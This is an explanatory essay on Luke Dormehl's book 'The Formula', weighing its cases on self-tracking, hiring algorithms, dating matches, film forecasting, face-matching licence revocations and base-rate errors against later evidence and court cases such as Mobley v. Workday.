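# Luke Dormehl's "The Formula" (2014): its argument about algorithms, its cases and what became of them

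## What does "The Formula" argue?

Luke Dormehl's *The Formula* (2014), subtitled *How Algorithms Solve All Our Problems... and Create More*, is a popular book about the spread of automated calculation into parts of life that people used to leave to judgement. Dormehl, a British technology journalist and filmmaker, was then writing for the American business magazine Fast Company and had already published a history of Apple. W H Allen published the book in London on 3 April 2014, and Perigee, a Penguin imprint, published the American edition that November. The book's four chapters cover the self, love, law and art, and a short conclusion discusses prediction.

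Dormehl defines an algorithm as a series of step-by-step instructions, usually for a computer, though a recipe for coffee would also qualify. Programmers can arrive at the instructions in two ways, and the difference matters to much of the book. They can write the rules by hand, such as showing an advertisement for running shoes to anyone who has visited a page about marathons. Or they can write a procedure that looks for patterns in past records. Given the browsing histories of ten thousand people, some of whom bought the shoes, such a procedure attaches a weight to each page, adjusts the weights until the totals separate buyers from non-buyers as well as possible, and then scores new visitors with the same weights. A page about porridge can count towards the score without anyone having decided that it should. Learned weights are harder to argue with than a hand-written rule, which anyone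 can read, because there may be no reason behind them that a person could put into words. Any prejudice in the old records also carries over into the new scores. Dormehl uses "algorithm" for both kinds of instructions and for data mining in general, and some reviewers objected to this loose usage.

### The belief behind the capital letters

Dormehl capitalises "The Formula" because he means a belief as well as a set of tools. His example comes from *Click*, a 2009 book by Bill Tancer, an analyst of online behaviour. Tancer heard a British psychologist on the radio explain a formula for the most depressing week of the year. It combined failed New Year's resolutions, credit-card debt from the holidays and bad weather, and the result was the third week of January. Tancer was unconvinced, and critics later attacked the formula for its lack of rigour. Dormehl is interested in Tancer's reason for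 doubting it, which was that he thought he had a better formula. Tancer never asked whether a formula could settle a matter as complex as depression.

The belief is that calculation can solve any problem and that the data already contains an objective answer for the right tool to find. A person can reject both ideas and still think calculation is very useful. Tancer's remark is weak evidence of an ideology, because wanting a better formula for gloomy weeks doesn't require thinking that everything has one. Dormehl says he had heard similar remarks for years, but the reader has to take some of that on trust until the later cases.

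Dormehl traces the idea to three older writers. He borrows a broad sense of "technique" from the political scientist Harold Lasswell, covering all the practices by which people turn resources into things they value, so The Formula includes the habits and hopes around a machine. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, writing in the 1960s, described a "Technical Man" who is always looking for "the one best way" to reach a goal and is so enthusiastic about clever means that he neglects ethical questions about them. Lewis Mumford, in the 1930s, wrote of a "will-to-order", a desire to reduce the processes of life to something regular and measurable. Dormehl gives the example of IQ, for which we take the abstract idea of intelligence, strip out most of its complexity and assign a number to what is left.

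The impulse is older than the computer, but Dormehl thinks its scale is new, since he can hardly name a field of work or leisure that people have not begun to treat this way. Veale (2015), in *Book Review The Formula by Luke Dormehl*, recommends the book to readers who want to understand mentalities that fit formulas to the world and also fit the world into formulas. Fitting the world into formulas is more worrying, because a bad formula for intelligence can harm children once a school uses it to sort them.

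Dormehl does not oppose algorithms. He borrows a remark usually credited to the cultural theorist Paul Virilio, that whoever invented the ship also invented the shipwreck, and adds that the inventor of the shipwreck also gave us the ship. He means that a tool brings benefits as well as failures. People could not find their way through 2.5 quintillion bytes of new data a day without algorithms of some kind. He returned to the remark in March 2018 in *Algorisky*, an episode of Mozilla's podcast IRL, and added that most people cannot see how these processes work. He also separated the cases by their stakes, since a poor book recommendation does the reader little harm but a mistaken decision to take away a driving licence is more serious.

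Dormehl ends the introduction by saying that algorithms are very good at producing answers, and that the real question is whether they give "the answers we want". This could mean correct answers, answers to the question we actually had, or merely welcome ones. The second reading fits the Tancer story best and is the most useful for understanding the cases. According to Leigh Mihlrad in Library Journal, Dormehl concludes that not everything should be subject to algorithms, at least for now.

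### Larry Smarr's numbers

The book's first case is Larry Smarr, a physicist and supercomputing expert who got a great deal out of measuring himself. When he moved to La Jolla, California, in 2000 to run a research institute, he was 51, weighed close to 200 pounds and had not exercised properly in years. Diet books struck him as arbitrary until he found one that treated the body as a system of interacting feedback loops. He started to write down his weight every day, broke his food down into protein, fat, carbohydrates, fibre, sugar and salt, bought heart-rate straps and Fitbits, and paid a private laboratory to test his blood and later his stool. He told Dormehl that people should think about their bodies the way an engineer thinks about a car, by working out what each subsystem needs.

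Smarr's blood tests showed too much C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation. (Dormehl writes "complex reactive proteins", a mistake that also appears in the transcript of one of Smarr's own talks.) A normal reading is below 1 milligram per litre. Smarr's was 5, then 10, then 15, although he had cut out the foods that he believed caused inflammation. He felt fine, and when he took his graphs to a doctor, the doctor called the data too "academic" for clinical practice and told him to come back when something was actually wrong. Several weeks later Smarr had a severe pain in his left side, and doctors diagnosed diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the wall of the colon. He kept testing, including for lactoferrin, a protein that white blood cells shed when they attack something. It should stay below 7, but his first result was 200, and by May 2011 it was 900. After reading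 the scientific literature, he concluded that he had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. By the time Dormehl wrote about him, he was tracking 150 variables and spending $5,000 to $10,000 a year on it.

MIT Technology Review's *The Patient of the Future* (2012) gives dates for some of the readings, and they strengthen Smarr's case. His C-reactive protein was 6.1 in November 2007, rose to 11.8 over the next seven months and was 14.5 during the attack. Antibiotics cleared up the symptoms and brought it down to 4.9. A doctor going by symptoms would then have called him cured, though the reading was still nearly five times the upper limit. In *Where There's Data There's Hope*, a talk to fellow self-trackers, Smarr called the doctor's usual opening question, "how do you feel", "next to useless".

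Yet the same history also gives reasons for doubt. A high C-reactive protein reading shows inflammation but not its cause. Smarr worried about his heart, and an ultrasound found a thickened carotid artery. A colonoscopy in December 2010 showed extensive diverticulitis, and the doctor who performed it told him he had no inflammatory bowel disease. "I was entirely led there by the biomarkers," Smarr says in the book. The account in MIT Technology Review gives more credit to William Sandborn, a gastroenterologist who had published research on lactoferrin and who tentatively diagnosed Crohn's after another colonoscopy.

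Taking many tests also produces false positives, results that flag a healthy person as ill. Laboratories commonly set a normal range so that 95 per cent of healthy people fall inside it. A healthy person who takes 100 independent tests should therefore expect about five abnormal results, and the chance of getting none is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6 per cent. Real markers tend to move together, so the exact figures would differ, but anyone who measures this much will get some false positives. Smarr's own readings were far from borderline. Sandborn told MIT Technology Review that overtesting wastes money and can lead to false positives that do harm, and that none of this applied to Smarr. That seems fair, but it makes Smarr a poor guide to what would happen to everyone else, especially since a book's opening example is chosen because the tracking found something.

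Even the line between normal and abnormal is less objective than it looks on a graph. H. Gilbert Welch, a physician who studies overdiagnosis, wrote in Dartmouth Medicine that expert panels choose the cutoffs for many conditions, and that value judgements and even financial interests influence their choices.

Early knowledge did not protect Smarr from the disease. Bigelow reports in *Larry Smarr Drives Innovation as Experimental Patient of the Future* that by October 2016 inflammation had narrowed the opening of his colon from the normal 40 millimetres to 4. Surgeons removed the damaged section on 29 November, and Smarr worked 3D imaging of his colon into the operation.

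His larger bet, that the numbers change before the patient feels any different, has since found some support in groups of patients. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* (2025) describes a study of 309 people with inflammatory bowel disease in which patterns of heart-rate variability changed up to seven weeks before a flare. According to *Digital biomarkers and artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants wore ordinary Apple Watches, Fitbits and Oura rings. But they had already been diagnosed, and a warning sign is far more likely to be right in a group where flares are common than in the general public, where few people have the disease.

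### Do ordinary trackers help?

Unlike Smarr, who had a supercomputer centre and a scientist's training, most members of the Quantified Self movement have a wristband and an app. The Wired editors Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded the movement in the mid-2000s under the motto "self-knowledge through numbers". Dormehl describes "Michael", who sleeps in a sensor headband, has software analyse the mood of his morning writing, and feels off for the rest of the day if he misses a step. "Angela" believed she was in her dream job until an app that asked for her mood several times a day produced a low score for work, and she quit. The app may have uncovered something she had been hiding from herself, or she may have relied on an average instead of her own judgment. Dormehl adapts Descartes for such people: I measure, therefore I exist. He worries about what happens to the parts of a person that do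 not produce a number.

Researchers can test whether the measuring improves anyone's health, and the devices did badly in the first large trials. The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016) summarises one at the University of Pittsburgh, with 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35. All had a low-calorie diet, an exercise plan and group counselling. After six months, one group began to log food and activity on a website, while the other got a wearable device that monitored them. At 24 months the website group had lost 5.9 kilograms and the wearable group 3.5, a difference of 2.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 3.7). About a quarter of the participants did not finish. Both groups were tracking themselves, so the result is not quite evidence against self-tracking, although people often cite it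 that way. Perhaps typing in the numbers itself helped people lose weight, though the trial could not show that.

Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues did include people with no device in *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*. They randomly assigned employees in Singapore to no tracker, a tracker alone, a tracker with cash rewards, or a tracker with donations to charity. According to Healio's *Activity trackers fail to improve health outcomes, with or without incentives* (2016), there were 800 employees, and the gain over a year was 16 minutes of aerobic activity a week, with no improvement in weight, blood pressure or fitness. The rewards stopped after six months. KQED's *Is Fitbit Study Another Black Mark for Wearables* reports that 90 per cent had stopped wearing the device by the end of the year.

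Later evidence is more favourable, at least for walking. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications for increasing physical activity* (Hamdani, Saragiotto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 randomised trials with 4,148 people aged 60 and over. Compared with little or no intervention, programmes with trackers added 1,671 steps a day around the time they ended, but the reviewers call this figure very uncertain because results varied so much across the 37 trials behind it. At 12 months the gain was 1,838 steps a day, based on only six trials but with moderate certainty. Both gains are well above the 775 steps that the reviewers consider a worthwhile difference. At 24 months the effect was uncertain, and effects on quality of life and mental health were small or unclear. In most of the trials the tracker was one part of a wider programme, which may have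 increased the effect. *From data to action* (2026) cites an analysis of 23 trials in which programmes that added counselling and goal-setting had effects about 50 per cent larger than the device alone.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from more walking to better health. *Digital health solutions for chronic disease physical activity management* (2026) reports a median gain of 1,312 steps a day from an overview of 51 earlier reviews, 72.5 per cent of which were of critically low quality. It also cites an analysis of 35 studies, mostly of people with chronic conditions, that found improvements in blood pressure, waist size and cholesterol. People who are already ill may have more to gain than office workers in Singapore. On the whole, the trials support a modest version of Smarr's view, in which seeing a number helps people change a habit for a while if they also have other help.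 They provide little evidence that seeing the number is enough by itself.

Most of what a smartwatch displays consists of predictions that proprietary algorithms make from raw sensor signals, rather than plain measurements, according to *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (2026). Smarr could look up what a lactoferrin test detects, but a smartwatch owner usually cannot find out how the manufacturer arrived at a score.

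### Profiles that other people keep

Self-trackers choose what to count, and Dormehl reads their hobby partly as an attempt to take back control, in the spirit of the American frontier. The rest of his first chapter is about tracking that people do not choose. Companies log people's page visits, searches and purchases, and infer their gender, race, social class, interests and disposable income. William James wrote in 1890 that a man's self is the sum of all that he can call his, including his yacht and his bank account. Dormehl's "algorithmic self" is a version of this that strangers assemble from a person's browsing records.

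His main example is Quantcast, a San Francisco firm that started in 2006 and had raised more than $53 million. Its co-founder Konrad Feldman had earlier built software that searched bank transactions for money laundering. Feldman explains that advertisers used to guess who their ideal customer was. Quantcast instead looks at who actually responded to a campaign and finds the traits they share, so its algorithm is learned rather than hand-written. The company boasted in its promotional material, "We know before you do." Dormehl quotes such lines with some irony but offers little to counter them. He also offers little to counter the claims of Mattersight, a Chicago company that matches callers to call-centre agents by personality type. Mattersight says a good match resolves 92 per cent of problems in five minutes, and a bad one 47 per cent in ten. Such marketing figures are weak evidence that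 the profiles are accurate. The worry about profiling does not depend on accuracy, though, because even a wrong profile determines which offers a person sees, and the person cannot easily inspect or correct it.

Others can also use the data people collect for themselves. On the IRL podcast in 2018, Dormehl described a murder case then under way in Germany. The victim was a 19-year-old woman, and no surveillance footage accounted for the suspect's movements. Investigators got into his iPhone and found health data that included a count of the flights of stairs he had climbed. The count was consistent with someone going up and down the riverbank where she had vanished. Investigators repeated the movements, and the phone recorded the same thing. Dormehl found it intriguing that data people gather about themselves could one day put them in prison. The case is also a good small test of his thesis.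 The phone had wrongly recorded the riverbank as stairs, and its count became evidence once people had worked out what it might represent and checked at the river.

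## Can algorithms pick employees, partners and hit films?

*The Formula* also covers companies that use profiles to predict who will do a job well, which two people will suit each other, and how much money a film will make. These predictions can be wrong, and they are hard to check because the people using such a system mostly see how its approvals turned out. They have no easy way to count the good candidates it turned away, since a rejected applicant never does the job, two people whom a dating site keeps apart never meet, and nobody learns what an unfilmed script would have earned.

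### Gild and Mattersight

Gild, a recruitment company founded in 2011, looked for programmers. According to Fortune's *How Gild aims to turn tech hiring on its head* (2012), its software ranked them by the quality of their open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. A candidate's profile could later draw on up to 55,000 data points, according to MIT Sloan's *Facing down employment discrimination with an algorithm*. The company's favourite success story was Jade Dominguez, a 26-year-old college dropout living on credit-card debt in South Pasadena while he taught himself to program. Gild's algorithm rated him the second-best Ruby developer in Los Angeles, and the company hired him itself.

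Vivienne Ming, a theoretical neuroscientist who was then Gild's chief scientist, told Dormehl that hiring managers make snap judgments based on looks when they ought to have an accurate picture of the person. Ming later told students at MIT that recruiters give a résumé five seconds, enough to see the name, the school and the last job, and that Dominguez would have failed on all three. Ming also estimated from Gild's data that a man called José needed a master's degree or more to qualify for the same software jobs in Silicon Valley as a man called Joe with no degree.

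There is strong evidence that human recruiters are biased. Researchers have sent employers fictitious applications under different names, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the main results. In Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

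Gild's score was not necessarily any better. Dominguez is one case, which Gild picked, and Gild, as his employer, also judged him a success. A proper test would compare the later work of people hired on the score with that of people hired in the usual way, and would include some low scorers. Public code is also an uneven source, since good programmers whose work all belongs to their employers have little of it to rank. Ming also told Dormehl, more modestly, that customers flooded with résumés needed Gild to find "different people", and Dominguez is reasonable evidence for that. Ming left in 2014. The investment firm Citadel later bought Gild, according to *Citadel acquired Gild*, a notice from Motu Novu, which had Gild as a client.

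Mattersight predicted which call-centre agent would get on with which caller. Its algorithms analysed a caller's speech patterns and choice of words, including any use of "um" or "err", and assigned the caller one of six personality types. The software then sent the caller to an agent of a similar type. The clinical psychologist Taibi Kahler had developed the types after noticing, as an intern at a psychiatric hospital in the 1970s, that certain patterns of speech came before episodes of distress.

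Mattersight's marketing figures work out at about 5.4 minutes of talk per solved problem for a good match and about 21 for a conflicting one. They don't show how much better the software is than sending callers to whoever is free, which would produce plenty of good matches by luck. The call-centre software company NICE bought Mattersight in 2018.

### Hiring software after Gild

Amazon built, and later abandoned, a model for reading résumés that reproduced the prejudice Ming wanted to remove. The company trained it on its own hiring data from a decade in which it had mostly hired men. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the model marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as having attended an all-women college. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits the journalist Jeffrey Dastin with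 reporting in 2018 that the model penalised the word "women's".

Removing names and résumés does not solve the problem. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. It then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

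US regulators look for adverse impact by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Across the pymetrics jobs, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But the legal test applies to each job separately, and the models failed it for Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for those positions. The company had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games contained no obvious information about race. Only about 40 per cent of applicants gave their race, so the figures are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

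In the same data, 4 per cent of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, more than chance would predict. A prejudiced manager could not cause this alone. Some of these applicants may simply have been weak candidates. But 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so anyone rejected by one company was also rejected by the others that used the same model. In a simulation where everyone applied everywhere, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model.

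Employers can now give résumés to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names after correction for multiple tests, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, one by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

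This is good evidence that the direction of bias can change, but the contrast between old and new models rests on a single old model. The experiment also tested the models themselves, not the products employers buy. The choice of model mattered far more than the candidate's name, since one model approved 13 per cent of candidates and another 91 per cent. The study could not show which was better at finding good employees. Results of this kind are also fragile. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication across hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and whether the model was asked for a rating or a ranking mattered about as much as the names.

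The largest legal test is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers using its systems had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed one of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The stakes are large because employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024.

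In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens people out for "proxy indicators" of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and its customers make the decisions. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

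Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of those 15,000 people. That may be true, but applicants normally can't find out whether they were scored, which is partly why the evidence is missing. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This would be stronger evidence if the declarations came from a random sample of applicants, but people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, with or without the software.

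### Did the lawyers disappear?

Software that chooses workers may also replace them. According to Lloyd Downey's Goodreads review of the book, Dormehl reports that several experts predicted the number of lawyers would fall by 10 to 40 per cent in the decade from 2012. The American Bar Association counted about 1.25 million active lawyers in the United States in 2012 and about 1.33 million in 2022, a rise of about 6 per cent, roughly in line with the population. Even the low end of the forecast was therefore wrong for the United States.

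Automated document review shows how a technology can take over legal work without reducing the number of lawyers. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the relevant documents, and there may be millions to search. Lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns which words and other features go with each mark. It then ranks the remaining documents so that people can read the likeliest first. This saves a great deal of reading, but somebody still has to mark the sample, decide which documents are confidential and argue with the other side about whether the search was good enough. The forecasters seem to have treated one time-consuming task as if it were the whole job. The decade they forecast ended just as capable language models were arriving, so the failure of this forecast is poor evidence about the next ten years.

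Downey also reports that the book quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's prediction that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and parole board members, while those of gardeners, receptionists and cooks would stay secure. The passage gives no deadline, so the prediction is much harder to prove wrong.

### Who is liked, and who likes whom

The dating site eHarmony offered members partners "prescreened for deep compatibility" on 29 dimensions. *The Love Algorithm* (Druhora, 2016) describes how it worked. Members filled in a personality questionnaire, which had shrunk from about 500 questions to 145. The site compared their profiles using models based on marriage research and a sample of thousands of couples, and each night it produced a list of suggested partners. Jonathan Morra, who led the company's data science, said that "love is quantifiable", which sums up the idea behind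 The Formula.

Researchers at the University of Southern California were helping eHarmony to shorten the questionnaire further. They looked for hidden factors behind answers that tend to go together, so that one question about generosity might replace several. One researcher asked whether 50 questions could keep 99 per cent of the information. That information is about a person's other answers, so a short questionnaire could reproduce the long one almost perfectly and still be no use for predicting whether two people will be happy together.

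As evidence that its couples were happy, eHarmony said that they accounted for nearly 5 per cent of marriages in the United States, and that a 2012 study had found that they divorced at about half the rate of other couples. The first figure mostly reflects how many people used the site. The second is more interesting, but people who pay for a service aimed at marriage and answer hundreds of questions are probably keener on a lasting marriage to begin with. To separate the effect of the matching from that of their motives, eHarmony would have had to pair some members at random and tell them that the algorithm had chosen their partners.

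In 2012, Eli Finkel and colleagues reviewed the research on online dating. In their New York Times summary, *The Dubious Science of Online Dating*, they conclude that such sites probably cannot do what they claim, though they admit that it is hard to be certain because the sites had not disclosed their algorithms. A large part of the problem is that a site collects its data before two people have met, while much of what makes a relationship last depends on how they treat each other afterwards and on what happens to them.

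Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Finkel tested a version of the idea in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). They needed to separate three things that a single rating mixes together. Suppose the average rating at a speed-dating event is 5 out of 9. Anna is easily pleased and rates everyone a point above average, and Ben is popular and gets two points more than average from everyone. We would then expect Anna to give Ben an 8. If she gives him a 9, the extra point is her particular liking for him. In symbols, the rating that person i gives person j is

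rating = average + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + relationship effect of i and j

The actor effect is how much someone tends to like people in general, and the partner effect is how much people in general like that person. Only the relationship effect is about compatibility, and in practice researchers have to separate it from random error in the ratings. A matching site needs to predict the relationship effect, since a site that could only predict popularity would send everyone to the same few people.

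In two speed-dating studies, single people answered more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences, then had a four-minute date with every person of the opposite sex at their event. The researchers could therefore also see what happened between people whom an algorithm would have kept apart. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict people's ratings of their dates from the answers. The models explained 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in how much people liked others in general and 7 to 27 per cent of the variation in how much others liked them. They could not predict at all how much more or less one person would like another than these two general tendencies would suggest.

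The study is a serious problem for matching by questionnaire, because the researchers gave the algorithm many traits and it could not use them to predict which two people would be especially attracted to each other. However, the study looked at four-minute meetings, not marriages, and eHarmony might reply that it never promised instant attraction. A dating site can still be useful by introducing people who would not otherwise have met, but it doesn't need a compatibility formula to do that.

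### Forecasting from a script

The British company Epagogix forecasts how much a film will make before anyone shoots it. According to the Irish Times' *Hollywood's best friend at the box office just might be an algorithm*, people first read the script and score a large number of elements, including the location, the main characters and the plot twists. A neural network, a program that learns from past examples how to combine inputs, turns these scores into predicted takings. It does more than add up the scores, because the value of one element can depend on the others. The company then suggests changes to the script. The method relies on human judgment, which limits its objectivity, since two readers could disagree about how good a twist is.

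Nick Meaney, the chief executive, said that the first network, built from historical data, could predict a film's success to within 12 per cent, 85 per cent of the time. By that claim, about one forecast in seven misses by more, and the figure would be much less impressive if the network had already learned from the films in the test. Meaney would not name clients or explain exactly how the system works. He described one script that a client dropped after a poor score and that a rival studio then filmed at a loss of $80 million. Outsiders rarely get to see what happened to a rejected script, but Meaney chose this example, so it may not be typical.

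A later company, ScriptBook, published a forecast that outsiders could check. According to No Film School's *Can AI Predict a Movie's Success?*, it analysed the script of the science-fiction film *Passengers* before production and predicted US takings of $118.1 million. The film took just over $100 million, so the forecast was up to 18 per cent too high. That is respectable for a forecast based on a script, but outside the margin Epagogix claimed for its own forecasts.

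ScriptBook also reported a test on 62 films from 2014 and 2015. It approved all 30 that did well and rejected 22 of the 32 that lost money, so it was right 84 per cent of the time. However, it had trained its program on scripts of films released between 1970 and 2016. Unless it left out the test films, the training data already included their results. About half the test films lost money, whereas No Film School puts the share for all films at almost 90 per cent. With the same error rates, if 90 out of 100 films were going to lose money, the program would approve the 10 good ones and about 28 of the losers, so most of its approvals would be wrong.

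A model of past hits may also fail on the films that change the industry. Laboratorium's *The Formulaic*, a blog post about Epagogix, argues that such a program could tell a good Western from a mediocre one but would never have invented the Western. Studios make original films partly because nobody can be sure what will sell, and those films teach audiences to enjoy new things. A reader replied that studios already want formulaic films, and that a director like Pedro Almodóvar would not use the service anyway. Meaney answered that an unusual script could still score well unless it was "totally unique in myriad ways". His answer largely concedes the point about new forms, but very few scripts are that original, and human executives turn down unfamiliar work too.

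The screenwriting network The Black List offered writers ScriptBook's reports for $100 each, but withdrew them within days after writers protested. Studios have been more receptive. In 2020, Warner Bros. signed a deal with Cinelytic, whose software estimates a planned film's revenue from information such as its cast. Cinelytic presented the software as an aid to executives, who would still choose the films. The public evidence for forecasts from scripts still consists mainly of results the companies selected themselves. A studio could settle much of the argument by sealing its forecasts for a year's films, including those it expected to fail, and opening them after release.

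## What happens when algorithms police and judge?

In April 2011 the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles wrote to John Gass, a driver without a traffic violation in years, to tell him that it had revoked his licence and that he had to stop driving immediately. He learned why only after several frantic phone calls and a hearing with registry officials. The registry ran face-matching software over millions of licence photographs to find people with false identities, and the software had flagged his photograph as too similar to another driver's (Dormehl 2014, *Algorithms Are Great and All, but They Can Also Ruin Your Life*, the extract from the book in Slate).

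The registry held that clearing his name was Gass's own "burden", and that protecting the public outweighed the inconvenience to the few people it wrongly targeted. According to Popular Science's *Anti-Fraud Facial Recognition System Revokes the Wrong Person's License* (2011), he proved his identity within a couple of weeks. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Developments in Facial Recognition* (2011) asked how anyone could do that without a driving licence, the usual identity card in the United States. The registry could have asked Gass to come in before revoking his licence.

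Ten years later the acting registrar described the process to a state commission in *RMV's Utilization of Facial Recognition Software to Detect and Prevent Fraud* (Ogilvie, 2021). Each day the software compares about 6,000 new photographs with older pictures of the same people and with everyone else's, and flags 1,200 to 1,500 of the new ones. Staff find that most of these are photo or data errors and that about 50 need more research. A State Police team then recommends a criminal case, an administrative case or no action. Staff therefore dismiss roughly 96 per cent of what the software flags, though these figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the match in 2011.

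Lookalikes are bound to turn up in a search of this size. The registry has about 6 million active licences and identity cards, so checking 6,000 new photographs a day against them takes about 36 billion comparisons. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, it would still produce 36 false matches a day.

Dormehl's other main case is a benefits system in California. The state paid premiums for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, on behalf of some poor elderly and disabled people. Eighteen counties bought a computer system called CalWIN to run their public assistance, and began to introduce it in 2005. California Healthline's *Snag in Computer System Trips Up Medicare Benefits* quotes Melissa Rodgers, a legal aid lawyer whose organisation was suing the state. Rodgers said the old system kept people on unless they were no longer eligible,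 while CalWIN cut them off unless administrators intervened manually. Dormehl's wording suggests that the beneficiaries had to log in to prevent this, which seems to be a mistake. Thousands lost their cover without notice, and many found out when medical bills arrived. The state asked the counties to correct the error, but a spokesman said it was unclear whose job that was.

### Three kinds of opacity

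Neither Gass nor the Californians could find out how officials had reached a decision about them. This opacity can arise in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody tells the person affected. CalWIN's rule could be stated in one sentence, and a timely letter would have prevented much of the harm.

In other cases the method is secret. The registry's face-matching algorithm belongs to its vendor, so officials could tell Gass that it had matched him but not exactly how. An independent examiner with access to the software could help, even if the code never became public.

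Some learned systems are also hard for the people who built them to understand. Trey Popp, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, describes a program by the statistician Richard Berk that predicts which offenders will kill. It is a random forest, like the speed-dating researchers' models. Berk cannot say why it reaches a particular forecast, and publishing the code would not change that. He can still learn which information matters by measuring how much worse the forecasts become without it.

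Gass persuaded his hearing officer, but Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automation undermines hearings because people do not receive meaningful notice and hearing officers tend to assume that computers are infallible.

### Ten plotters in a million

Dormehl says that algorithms falsely profile roughly 1,500 airline travellers a week as terrorists. Past victims of data-matching errors include a four-year-old boy and an American Airlines pilot whom officials detained 80 times in one year. Better records could prevent many such mistakes, but the rarity of terrorist plotters is a deeper problem for data mining that searches for unknown ones.

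The share of a group that actually has what a test is looking for is called the base rate. As an illustration, suppose that one million people travel and ten of them are plotters. A test is 99 per cent accurate both ways, so it flags 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 9.9 plotters on average, which is nearly all of them. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 999,990 innocent travellers, or about 10,000 people. Therefore

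chance that a flagged traveller is a plotter = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

Although the test is "99 per cent accurate", only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent traveller in 100,000. No real test for terrorist intentions is likely to come close, because there are few past plots to learn from and they do not follow a common pattern. Dormehl quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that people should investigate possible plots and direct the computers, instead of letting the computers choose whom to investigate.

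A test with many false positives can still be useful. In the example, a flagged traveller is about 100 times as likely as the average traveller to be a plotter, and a second look at a passport does little harm. The harm depends on what officials do with a flag, and in Massachusetts they took away a licence.

### Bias without a biased official

Dormehl blames much of this on belief in algorithmic objectivity, the assumption that a decision is neutral because a machine made it. Danielle Citron, the law professor who wrote the article on due process, told him that people are so afraid of human bias that they become overconfident about computers. But people design the algorithms and can build their own biases into them. Dormehl adds that bias can come from patterns in the data, even if the programmer didn't intend it.

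His example is a study by Latanya Sweeney, a Black computer scientist at Harvard who noticed advertisements about arrest records beside Google search results. In work published in 2013, she searched for more than 2,000 real people's names, with first names given mostly to Black or mostly to White babies, on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's advertisements. On the Reuters site, 60 per cent of one background-check company's advertisements used the word "arrest" when the name was typically Black, compared with 48 per cent when it was typically White, a relative difference of 25 per cent. The wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

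Dormehl concludes that Google's tools were "inadvertently racist", which goes further than the study, since Sweeney left the cause open. The advertiser might have supplied different wording for different names, or Google's system, which learned to favour whichever version people clicked on, might have reproduced their prejudices. Dormehl prefers an explanation of the second sort, which is plausible, but outsiders could not see enough of the system to determine the cause.

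He also argues that an algorithm can affect far more people than one biased official can. The hiring models, for example, rejected the same applicants at several companies. But a single system can be easier to investigate. Sweeney could put thousands of names through the same search engine and count the results, which nobody could do with a prejudiced clerk.

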